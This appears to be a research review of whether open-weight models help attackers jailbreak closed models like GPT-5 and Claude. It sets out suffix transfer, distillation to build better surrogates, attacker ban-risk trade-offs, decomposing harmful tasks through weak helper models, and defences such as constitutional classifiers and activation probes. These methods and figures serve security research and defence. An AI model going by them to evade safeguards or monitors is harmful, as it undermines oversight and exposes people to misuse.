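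Angell doubts that one mechanism explains every jailbreak. Optimised suffixes seem to work largely by suppressing the refusal direction, while persona attacks may set a model's training to be helpful against its training to be harmless. Angell also raises the idea of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features can then interfere with one another, and a suffix might create interference that weakens refusal.

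### Training one model to resemble another

The team tested whether similarity causes transfer by making some models more similar and checking whether transfer increased. They chose three pairs of open models, pairing models from different families. In each pair, they trained the smaller model (the student) on the larger model's (the teacher's) answers to 52,000 instructions, all of them harmless.

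Besides the teacher's answers, which were all harmless, the students trained on 5,120 refusals of harmful requests that they had generated before the experiment. Training on harmless answers alone tends to damage a model's safeguards, and Angell said the students stopped refusing when the team left the refusals out.

Distillation made the student more similar to its teacher in all three pairs that crossed model families, mostly early in training. When Qwen 2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent to going from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 when Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen 2.5 7B and when Qwen 2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B. Distillation between two Llama 3 models had almost no effect on similarity, perhaps because the smaller model was already about as similar to the larger one as it could become.

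The team then measured transfer from the student to the teacher. They counted only attacks that reached a minimum strength on the student and calculated how often those attacks worked on the teacher:

transfer rate = attacks that are strong on the student and work on the teacher / attacks that are strong on the student

They first used the 10,329 existing inputs. The transfer rate increased in all three pairs, and Angell said the increase was largest for the pair with the largest models.

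Distillation could raise the transfer rate only by changing which inputs worked on the student, because the inputs and the teacher stayed the same. Suppose 20 of 100 inputs work on the teacher. Before distillation, 50 work on the student, including 15 of those 20, so the transfer rate is 30%. Afterwards, 30 work on the student, including the same 15, so the transfer rate is 50%. The attacker has no new attacks on the teacher, but can use the student to predict more accurately which existing ones will work.

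One well-known role-play jailbreak shows how this can happen. It was very effective on Qwen 2.5 7B, with an average strength of almost 0.9, but not on Llama 3.1 8B. After learning from Llama, Qwen resisted it much better, so attacks that would have counted as failed transfers no longer counted. When an audience member asked whether Qwen had acquired Llama's robustness or the fine-tuning itself had caused the change, Angell said the evidence could not show which.

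The other transfer test is better evidence that distillation can improve the attacks themselves. The researchers used GCG to build new suffixes on each student before and after distillation, with the same search budget. Suffixes built on the distilled students transferred better at every strength threshold. Angell described the improvement as marginal for the smallest pair and roughly 50% or more, in relative terms, for the larger pairs.

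Even this rate leaves out suffixes that failed on the student. If distillation made the student harder to attack, an attacker might have to discard more suffixes to find one worth sending. The transfer rate could then rise even if each search produced no more successful attacks.

With only three pairs, it is also hard to tell why the effect was larger in some than in others. Larger students had larger teachers, but Angell suspected that the student's size mattered more. An earlier version of the paper's abstract said that greater similarity "causally" increases transfer. The version for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, replaced "causally" with "systematically". The milder wording fits the evidence better, because distillation may change a student's style and refusals as well as its similarity to the teacher.

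The study tested only open models. But distillation requires only the teacher's answers, not its weights, and Angell and colleagues designed the experiment to resemble an attack on a closed model. The provider of such a model would receive tens of thousands of queries, none of them harmful, before the attacker sent any jailbreaks.

### Did Vicuna work because it learned from ChatGPT?

Zou and colleagues had already used distillation to explain Vicuna's success as a surrogate for GPT-3.5. They cited research on images that found attacks transfer better between a distilled model and its source than between independently trained models. They suggested testing this by distilling Claude and GPT-4 in the same way and checking whether attacks on those models improved.

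One of the paper's figures provides a partial version of this test. It compares suffixes built on different surrogates by their average success on closed models, and those built on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs did best. This suggests that learning from a closed model can make an open model a better surrogate. However, the distillation hypothesis predicts that these suffixes would work especially well on Claude, and an average over several closed models can't show whether they did.

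Later results with Vicuna are similarly ambiguous. The TAO-Attack suffix built on Vicuna-7B worked far better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on three other closed models, as one would expect if Vicuna had picked up weaknesses specific to ChatGPT. But GPT-3.5 was also easy to attack without Vicuna. Given enough tries, SALSA succeeded on nearly every request without learning from any Vicuna suffixes. The TAO-Attack result may therefore have had more to do with GPT-3.5's poor defences than with any special resemblance between the two models.

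Developers of open models have a commercial reason to train on a stronger closed model's answers, whether or not its owner allows it. If the distillation hypothesis is right, some may be unintentionally creating better surrogates for that closed model.

### The same ancestor, different refusals

An audience member at Angell's talk raised a serious objection to explaining transfer by similarity. A Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically just before and just after refusal training, yet it would refuse very different requests. Angell replied that a correlation found with harmless prompts is more impressive because such prompts are a weaker test of the relevant similarity, but accepted that counterexamples could exist.

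Related models do differ in this way. Vicuna-13B v1.5 and Llama 2's chat models were both built on Llama 2, but Ball and colleagues included Vicuna as an easy model to jailbreak and Llama 2 as a harder one. Angell's study probably understates the importance of such differences, because all 20 models had received some safety training.

In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that a small amount of additional training can block transfer even between two versions of one model. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna-13B to resist suffix attacks, keeping the original weights fixed and putting the changes in an add-on that used about 16 megabytes of memory. Suffixes built on the original models had high success rates against those models but never succeeded against the fine-tuned versions.

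This defence was purpose-built, so other light fine-tuning may not have the same effect. Du and colleagues chose 100 rare tokens as traps. They trained each model so that a suffix search would tend to drift towards these tokens, and so that suffixes containing them would be unlikely to produce harmful answers.

For comparison, Du and colleagues also trained models with ordinary refusal training, using the same harmful requests and the same kind of add-on. They attacked these models directly with AutoDAN, an automated method that evolves jailbreak prompts. Refusal training reduced AutoDAN's success rate from 29% to 14% on Llama 3 and from 49% to 20% on Vicuna, but made no real difference on Qwen, where the rates were 61% and 62%. These weren't transferred attacks, but the results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning protects models much less than Snare does.

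The reported success rates of zero depend partly on what counts as success. Du and colleagues exclude attacks that contain enough trap tokens for the defender to trace them. In one set of direct tests on the fine-tuned models, 91 of 300 attempts produced harmful answers, but the defender could trace all 91, so the reported success rate was zero. This exclusion matters less for suffixes built on the original models, because an ordinary search should not favor the trap tokens. In a test on the original Qwen model, none of the suffixes contained any.

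Snare had a less consistent effect on transfer to other models. Suffixes built on the fine-tuned Llama 3 were 61.4% less successful on other open models, in relative terms, than those built on the original. But fine-tuning Qwen and Vicuna did not consistently reduce the transfer of suffixes built on them. Fixing a weakness in one model doesn't necessarily stop attackers from using that model to find weaknesses in another.

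*One Leak Away* (2025) provides evidence that some weaknesses survive more ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from a pretrained model's activations, which jailbreaks would transfer to models fine-tuned from it. For models derived from Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, the classifiers were right at least about 75% of the time on a derived model they had not been trained on. Activations from about the 15th layer onwards gave the best results.

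Whether 75% accuracy is good depends on how many of the jailbreaks transferred. If three quarters had failed to transfer, a classifier that always predicted failure would have been just as accurate. If the prediction beats that baseline, attackers can learn something about a fine-tuned model from its public base model alone. That is a concern for any company that fine-tunes an open model and sells closed access to it.

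The makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish the models they start from, so an attacker can't begin with a direct ancestor. Differences in safety training and filtering probably matter more for these models. The attacks that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed worked far more often on GPT-5 than on Claude, even though both were presumably trained on much of the same web text.

### How much do models' weaknesses overlap?

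If models mostly share their weaknesses, they should fail on the same harmful requests. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (Xiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) incidentally provides data on this. It considers an attacker who sends a harmful request to several models and needs only one of them to comply. Each model received an attack built for it, so the study doesn't measure transfer.

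If four models failed on the same requests, attacking all four would work no more often than attacking the most vulnerable one. If their failures were independent, the chance of success on at least one would be

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

where each p is the success rate on one model. GCG succeeded on 24.0% of AdvBench requests to Gemma 2 9B, 36.5% to Vicuna-7B, 28.8% to Llama 3.1 8B and 46.2% to Mistral 7B. Complete overlap would give a combined rate of 46.2%, and independence would give 1 − (0.760 × 0.635 × 0.712 × 0.538), or 81.5%. The measured rate was 75.0%.

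The same calculation is possible for the paper's attacks on image-reading models, which used a method called MLAI.

| Models attacked | Most vulnerable model alone | At least one model, measured | At least one model, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four text models from different families | 46.2% | 75.0% | 81.5% |
| Four image-reading models from different families | 77.7% | 89.1% | 97.6% |
| Four models from the LLaVA family | 75.2% | 87.6% | 95.1% |
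| Two sizes of LLaVA-1.6 | 34.3% | 38.9% | 45.3% |

The text models' results were fairly close to independent. Some overlap is inevitable because some requests are easier to get past any model, so these results suggest at most a limited role for shared weaknesses. However, they may exaggerate the differences between models, because a GCG search can fail by chance and make two equally vulnerable models appear to differ.

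Belonging to the same family made little difference among the image-reading models. The four LLaVA models gave almost the same pattern as the four models from different families. The overlap in successful attacks was clearer between the two sizes of LLaVA-1.6. Attacks succeeded for 16.7% of requests on the larger model, 34.3% on the smaller, and 38.9% on at least one of them. That means 12.1% succeeded on both, about twice the 5.7% expected if successes were independent.

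Xiang and colleagues also found that the benefit of attacking several models shrank when the models came from the same family and version. This is consistent with the finding that image jailbreaks transferred only between near-identical models. Some models in a family resemble each other much more closely than others, so a shared family name is a poor guide to whether models share weaknesses.

### Are open models from the same developer better surrogates?

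OpenAI publishes the weights of gpt-oss and sells access to GPT. Google publishes the weights of Gemma, which it describes as based on Gemini research and technology, and sells access to Gemini. Open and closed models from the same developer may share more, including training data and safety methods, than models from different companies do. The open model could therefore be especially useful to someone attacking the closed one.

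An early experiment by Jones and colleagues, which Zou and colleagues cite, is consistent with this. About half of a set of three-token prompts built to make the open GPT-2 produce toxic text also worked on davinci-002, a later OpenAI model available only through the company's interface. But eliciting toxic text is different from getting a modern chatbot to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The result also can't show whether another company's model would have been a worse surrogate.

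Showing that a shared developer helps requires at least two surrogates and two targets. Otherwise, a surrogate that produces good attacks in general, or a target that is easy to attack, could be mistaken for a family resemblance. One way to estimate the advantage is

family advantage = (related surrogate − unrelated surrogate, on the related target) − (related surrogate − unrelated surrogate, on an unrelated target)

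Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed attacks among open models, and their results allow this calculation. On gpt-oss-20b, attacks found on gpt-oss-120b succeeded 72% of the time, and those found on Qwen3-8B succeeded 16% of the time. On Llama 3.1 70B, the success rates were 46% for attacks found on gpt-oss-120b and 64% for those found on Qwen3-8B. The estimated family advantage is (72 − 16) − (46 − 64), or 74 percentage points.

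The advantage of attacking from a model in the same family is smaller when attacks transfer from gpt-oss-20b to gpt-oss-120b than in the reverse direction. Attacks from gpt-oss-20b succeeded on gpt-oss-120b 24% of the time, compared with 2% for attacks from Qwen, a gap of 22 points. On Llama 3.1 70B, the rates were 70% and 64%, a gap of 6 points. The same-family advantage is the difference between these gaps, or 16 points. The two gpt-oss models seem to share weaknesses that Qwen and Llama lack.

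There is no clear sign that this resemblance extends to GPT-5. Attacks from gpt-oss-120b worked equally often on GPT-5 and on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Equal rates don't rule out that attacks transfer better between models from the same developer, because GPT-5 may be harder to attack in general. Testing this would require replaying attacks from an equally strong open model by another developer on the same two targets.

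The prompt injection tests by Korgul and colleagues compare several open models with GPT-5. Based on counts estimated from their published percentages, the odds of an injection working on GPT-5 were about 18 times as high if it had worked on gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's own open model, as if it had failed there. The ratio was about 32 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 14 for DeepSeek-R1, so OpenAI's model was not the best predictor of which injections would work on GPT-5. The difference between 18 and 32 could be due to chance, since it depends on a few dozen injections, but a large advantage for a model from the same developer should have been visible.

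Prompt injection suffixes built on a small Qwen model worked much better on other Qwen models than on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. That could reflect similarities among Qwen models, weaker defences in the other Qwen models, or both. Testing suffixes built on a model from another family against the same targets would help separate these explanations.

The technology that Gemma and Gemini share is a reason to run this kind of test on them, but not evidence of the result. The failed transfers between the two sizes of Llama 2 show that having the same developer doesn't guarantee transfer. The details of training may matter more, but outsiders usually know little about how a company trained its closed model.

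Distillation could make it less important which models a developer releases openly. In the experiments by Angell and colleagues, Qwen became a better surrogate for Gemma after training on Gemma's harmless answers, even though different companies had made the two models. If this also works with closed teachers, attackers could train a surrogate for a company's closed model even if the company never releases a similar one. They would still need an open model to train, but another company could have released it.

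## How much do open weights add to what attackers can already do?

Attackers with no open model can still attack GPT, Claude or Gemini directly. They can write jailbreaks by hand, run a program that revises its messages based on the model's replies, or pay to fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service. The better and cheaper these direct attacks are, the less an open model can add.

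### Success rates without a surrogate

Some direct attacks succeed almost every time. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports average success rates of 99.67% and 98.33% on two sets of harmful requests, across six models that included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because no model's rate can exceed 100%, even the lower average implies a success rate of at least about 90% on every model. By comparison, the attacks that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed from an open surrogate succeeded 70% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash.

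Other results vary as widely as those for transferred attacks. *ICON* (2026) describes an attack spread over several messages and also tests Crescendo, an older method that escalates gradually over a conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the networking company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models with single messages and longer conversations. The table combines the *ICON* results with Cisco's published rates.

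| Direct attack | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ICON* | GPT-5.1: 96.5% | Gemini 3 Pro: 92.5% | Claude 4.5: 97.0% |
| Crescendo, in the *ICON* tests | GPT-5.1: 85.0% | Gemini 3 Pro: 90.5% | Claude 4.5: 92.5% |
| Conversations, Conley and Chang | GPT-5.4: 24.68% | Gemini 3 Pro: 73.35% | Claude models: 11.16–16.20% |
| Single messages, Conley and Chang | GPT-5.4: 2.74% | Gemini 3 Pro: 18.10% | Claude models: 2.19–3.64% |

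The requests and judges differ between the studies, so the table can't show how much better one attack is than another.

Song and colleagues provide one of the few comparisons within a single study. On HarmBench requests to Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker they trained on an open model succeeded within ten tries 52.8% of the time, compared with 40.9% for Crescendo. On a single try, the rates were 13.2% and 10.7%. Crescendo normally adapts each message to the target's replies. If they ran it that way, training on an open model added about 12 percentage points over ten tries and 2.5 points on a single try. These differences may overstate what open weights add, since the *ICON* attack did better than Crescendo on all three closed models in the table.

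People also find jailbreaks without automated search. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examines 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked safeguards already in use. Some of the testers worked for the British and American government AI safety institutes, and others submitted their findings to Anthropic for a reward. Davies, a researcher whose team tests safeguards with several leading developers, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team had jailbroken every leading model it tested, though newer safeguards made this take much more effort.

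For prompt injection, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compares people with an automated search in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, although many people took part and most attempts may have failed. In two set-ups with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the automated search reached a 90% success rate, with medians of 22 and 30 queries to the target. A fixed attack succeeded 28% and 15% of the time in those set-ups.

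### What a direct attack costs

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them in 1,000 random ways. Experts then added 500 more combinations. The researchers left out every method that searches for an attack by repeatedly querying a model or using its gradients, so none of these attacks depended on a surrogate.

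| Closed model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 figure, from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a lower bound. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

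These results suggest that open weights add little for someone attacking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A jailbreak that works across a whole area costs only $58 or $278, so a surrogate can't save much money, and the expert results suggest that skill helps far more. A surrogate could in principle help more against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the cheap attacks failed on them, but nobody appears to have tested whether attacks developed on an open model would succeed.

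Single attacks cost even less. *AMT-X* (2026) puts the cost of an automated multi-message attack at about seven US cents, most of which pays for the target's replies. Successful attacks took a median of two messages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, itself a closed model, wrote the attack messages.

### Fine-tuning services

Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through a paid service. The customer supplies training examples, and the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) used these services to remove the refusals of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request, and none had an average harmfulness score above 6%. Afterwards, all three scored above 80% and seldom refused.

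An attacker who can fine-tune a closed model to comply with harmful requests doesn't need to transfer a jailbreak from an open-weight surrogate. However, this attack works only on models that the developer offers for fine-tuning, which are not always its best. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, was available for fine-tuning but was the smallest model in its generation.

The developer can also inspect the training examples and the model's later answers. Murphy and colleagues wrote that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped their attacks. Their results date from February 2025, and the companies may have added such protections since.

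### Does a surrogate save computing?

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks by how much computing they use. It tests one attack that needs gradients (GCG) and two that need only the model's replies (PAIR and a set of fixed jailbreak templates).

Running a model with N weights on L tokens takes about 2NL arithmetic operations. Each GCG step runs the model on 128 candidate suffixes and calculates a gradient, which the researchers counted as three more runs:

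cost of one GCG search step ≈ (128 + 3) × 2NL

For a model with seven billion weights and an input of 100 tokens, this comes to about 183 trillion operations. Generating one 250-token reply to a template takes about 3.5 trillion. Every attack also needs compute for a judge to score the replies.

On the open model Qwen2.5-7B, GCG used far more computing than the other attacks and succeeded less often.

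| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B | Computing needed to reach 50% success (trillion operations per request) | Success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 400 | 73% |
| PAIR | 39 | 97% |
| Templates | 23 | 94% |

Ten steps is very few for GCG, which Zou and colleagues ran for 500. A longer search would probably succeed more often, but it would use more compute.

Ehghaghi and colleagues then built GCG suffixes on a surrogate and tried them on Qwen3-8B. The success rate rose quickly at first but levelled off at 15%. They concluded that an attacker can save compute by searching on a small surrogate, because each step takes less compute there. This saving holds for GCG, but it doesn't show that using a surrogate works better than attacking the target directly. They report no direct attacks on Qwen3-8B. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, PAIR succeeded on 98% of requests and templates on 86%.

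The target, Qwen3-8B, was only a stand-in for a closed model. Its weights are public, and the test included none of the filters or account checks that a company might add. The paper also identifies the surrogate inconsistently, as Tulu3-8B-DPO in the description of the experiment and as Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results. If it was Qwen2.5-0.5B, the surrogate was tiny, but the same company developed both models, which may have helped the attacks transfer.

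Attackers are unlikely to choose an attack based on how much computing it needs. The GCG attack took three to ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request.

### What private trials are worth

Open weights give an attacker gradients and unlimited private trials. The trials are probably more useful, because searches without gradients can do nearly as well as searches with them. If Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues had run their search on GPT-5 itself, OpenAI could have seen up to 5,000 attempts instead of 40 finished attacks.

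How much this secrecy helps depends on how likely a suspicious query is to get the attacker banned. If each query independently carries a risk p, the chance of surviving n queries is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With an invented risk of 2%, an attacker survives 100 queries about 13% of the time and five queries about 90% of the time.

Sending fewer queries helps an attacker only if the attack still works. Suppose an attacker can either use 100 queries to the closed model to develop an attack that then works 90% of the time, or develop one on a surrogate and send the closed model five queries, with a 40% chance of success. A ban at any point ends either attempt.

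| Invented ban risk per query | Survives 5 queries | Survives 100 queries | Surrogate attack succeeds | Direct attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 90.5% | 40% | 81% |
| 1% | 95.1% | 36.6% | 38% | 33% |
| 2% | 90.4% | 13.3% | 36% | 12% |

Querying the closed model is the better choice for the attacker when the risk is below about 0.85%. Above that, using the surrogate is better, even though its attacks work less than half as often.

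This may overstate how final a ban is. An attacker who can easily open new accounts would lose two on average over 100 queries, at a 2% risk of a ban per query, and could then carry on. The surrogate would save them the price of about two accounts. But a company that looks for patterns across a user's messages may find 100 similar attempts much more suspicious than the formula implies.

Secrecy helps attackers most when an attack needs a very large number of queries. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports direct attacks on safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI that took 660,000 and 800,000 queries respectively, but cost only $330 and $210. If each query carried a 2% risk of losing an account, the attacker would have lost about 13,000 accounts in the first attack. Detection could therefore be a far bigger obstacle to such an attack than the fees.

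Private trials also have a limit, because a surrogate's replies are only a rough guide to the target's. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections by practising on other models. In one experiment, an attacker that got feedback from the model it was attacking after each attempt did better than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

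Feedback helps attackers more against some models than others. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, a single persuasive message with no feedback succeeded 7.63% of the time on Fable 5.1, within about a percentage point of a full search. It succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 3.00% on Opus 4.8, far below what a search achieved. Practising therefore helps little against a model like Fable 5.1, whether or not the attacker does it in private.

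Attackers can also get some secrecy without open weights. An attacker who wants to hide from OpenAI can practise on another company's closed model, although that company may notice. Closed models work as practice targets. Murphy and colleagues, for example, used a version of PAIR to refine prompts on GPT-4o mini before trying them on other models. Only a model on the attacker's own computer keeps the trials hidden from every company and lets the attacker continue for as long as they like.

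### Open models as helpers

An open model can also help an attacker use a closed model without jailbreaking it. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) studies an attacker who has a weak model that will answer anything and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model can't complete the harmful task alone, so it breaks the task into questions that look harmless, gets answers from the strong model, and combines them.

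The researchers measured what the attacker gains as "misuse uplift":

uplift = success with the strong model's help − success with the weak model alone

To measure this, the researchers needed questions that the weak model couldn't answer and the strong model would refuse to answer. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept a question only if several capable models agreed on the answer, safety-trained Claude models refused to reply, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. This left only 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity.

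GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly. With Qwen2.5-7B as the helper, the attacker got 45.3% right, and a helper fine-tuned to write better sub-questions raised this to 50.6%. The best ordinary jailbreak in the comparison reached 18.7%. Each attack could call GPT-5 up to 12 times per question.

The uplift is smaller than the rise from 1.3% to 50.6%. GPT-5 scored below chance on the multiple-choice questions because it refused to answer, while the weak model guessed and scored close to chance. Given how the researchers selected the questions, the weak model's score was probably no more than about 20%, which would make the uplift at least 30 percentage points. That is still a large effect, though it comes from only 50 questions.

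The helper made much less difference with closed models that refused less often. o3-mini answered 77.7% of the questions correctly when asked directly, and 81.2% with the fine-tuned helper. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the helper raised the score from 64.7% to 82.0%, but ordinary jailbreaks raised it as high as 88.7%.

This kind of attack uses open weights only for the helper, and often doesn't need them even there. GPT-4.1, a closed model, complied when Brown and colleagues asked it to write large numbers of unsafe questions for the benchmark, so it could presumably do some of the helper's work as well. A person with enough knowledge could also divide up the task without any model. An open helper is still more dependable, and the attacker can fine-tune it freely. Fine-tuning the helper raised success on o3 from 52.0% to 68.8%.

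The helper model does not have to be strong or recent. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, came out in 2024 and is small enough to run on a home computer. Brown and colleagues found similar uplift with stronger open models, so one more open release would probably add little to this attack. The attacker mainly needs a more capable closed model to answer the questions.

### Have attackers used surrogates in practice?

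No publicly documented incident appears to involve an attacker who developed a jailbreak on an open model and then used it on a closed one. The known cases mostly involve simpler methods. Brown and colleagues cite the man who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, after asking ChatGPT separate questions about matters such as the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. They also cite fraudulent job applicants who used language models for each stage of recruitment. Dividing a task in this way resembles the attack in Brown and colleagues' benchmark, but they don't describe an open model helping in either case.

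The jailbreak with the largest known consequences also seems to have been simple. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government was apparently worried about a jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

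Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. But Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) also quotes Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's underlying report. She said the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions, and that the government's response seemed disproportionate. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. None of these accounts mentions a surrogate.

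The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that attackers don't use surrogates. A company that receives a finished jailbreak usually can't tell whether the attacker developed it on an open model, copied it from a forum or wrote it by hand. Attackers may also have had little reason to use a surrogate while direct attacks were easy. That could change if more closed models become as hard to attack directly as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were in FAR.AI's tests.

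## Do open weights also help protect closed models?

Defenders can download open models too, and they use them to find flaws, study refusals and build filters. A jailbreak that works on an open surrogate must still get past the safeguards that the developer has built around the closed model, and an attacker can test against only some of these in private.

### The layers around a closed model

Refusal training changes the model itself. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic adds access controls, classifiers and offline monitoring, which looks for misuse after the fact. The classifiers are separate AI systems that check messages and answers and can block either. A developer can also patch any of these layers once it learns of an attack.

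| Layer | What an attacker can rehearse on an open model |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Part of it, if the two models refuse in similar ways |
| Message and answer classifiers | A rough imitation, using an open classifier |
| Checks on the target's activations | Very little, because they depend on the target's private weights |
| Account monitoring | Nothing |
| Patches | Nothing, because the downloaded model stays the same |

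An attacker can put an open classifier such as Llama Guard in front of an open-weight surrogate model and develop an attack against both. But the closed model's classifier has different weights and training data, so the attack has to transfer to both the closed model and its classifier.

A classifier that reads answers can also block a jailbreak without recognising the attack, because a jailbreak succeeds only if it produces a harmful answer, wherever the attacker developed it. The Azure filter that cut off GPT-5's answers in the tests by Lian and colleagues seems to have worked this way.

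### Constitutional classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making banned chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

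The first system checked messages and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could exploit this by scattering a harmful request through harmless material, or by having the model answer in code words that looked innocent on their own.

Such disguises can make the model much less useful. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. An attacker who loses that much performance might do better with an open model with its refusals removed.

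Cunningham and colleagues' "exchange" classifier reads each answer together with the message that prompted it. To save computing, they then added a cheaper classifier that checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the stronger one. In the final system, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the model computes anyway:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability. An attacker could train a similar probe on a surrogate, but the surrogate's activations are arranged differently, so an input that evades its probe may not evade the target's. The final system adds only about 1% to computing costs.

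Testers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it produced answers that met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
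|---|---|---|---|
| Separate message and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage system with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

These counts are too small to rank the newer systems. Even if the exchange classifier were no better than its predecessor, testers would have found two or fewer vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries about a fifth of the time. Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the earlier rate. That is better evidence of an improvement, although the questions and rewards differed between tests.

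No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that lacked probes, but they needed automated tools and substantial effort.

All these attacks were direct, so the results don't measure transfer, but they suggest that classifiers make a surrogate less useful. For example, the attacks in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* needed hundreds of thousands of queries to the real systems, which an attacker can't send in private.

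The protection is also narrow because the classifiers in these tests covered only the four kinds of weapons. They probably would not stop a transferred attack that asks for help with fraud.

### Newer safeguards

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that also cover cybersecurity. When a classifier blocks a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reports that outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Safety Institute had made early progress towards one.

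A later addition checks conversations after each answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude receives a short instruction to rate the conversation it has just had, including how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The company says the method has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods missed.

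A 1% false-positive rate still produces many false alarms. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, then in a million conversations the method would flag about 780 harmful ones and 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. The priority ratings help reviewers decide which flags to check first. Because the check comes after the answer, it can't stop a transferred jailbreak from working the first time, but it can make the jailbreak harder to use repeatedly.

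### Why a failed transfer is hard to interpret

An outsider usually sees only whether an attack worked. For a model behind a filter, the success rate is

success rate = share of attacks that the model complies with × share of those answers that the filter misses

A 20% success rate could mean that the model complied with 20% of attacks and the filter caught nothing, or that the model complied with 80% and the filter caught three quarters of the resulting answers. The surrogate would have been a much better guide to the model in the second case.

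Even an error message may not show which filter caused a failure. According to the notice that Lian and colleagues reproduce from their GPT-5 tests, the *prompt* had triggered Azure's policy, so a check on the incoming message may have caused some of the failures they attributed to a filter on answers.

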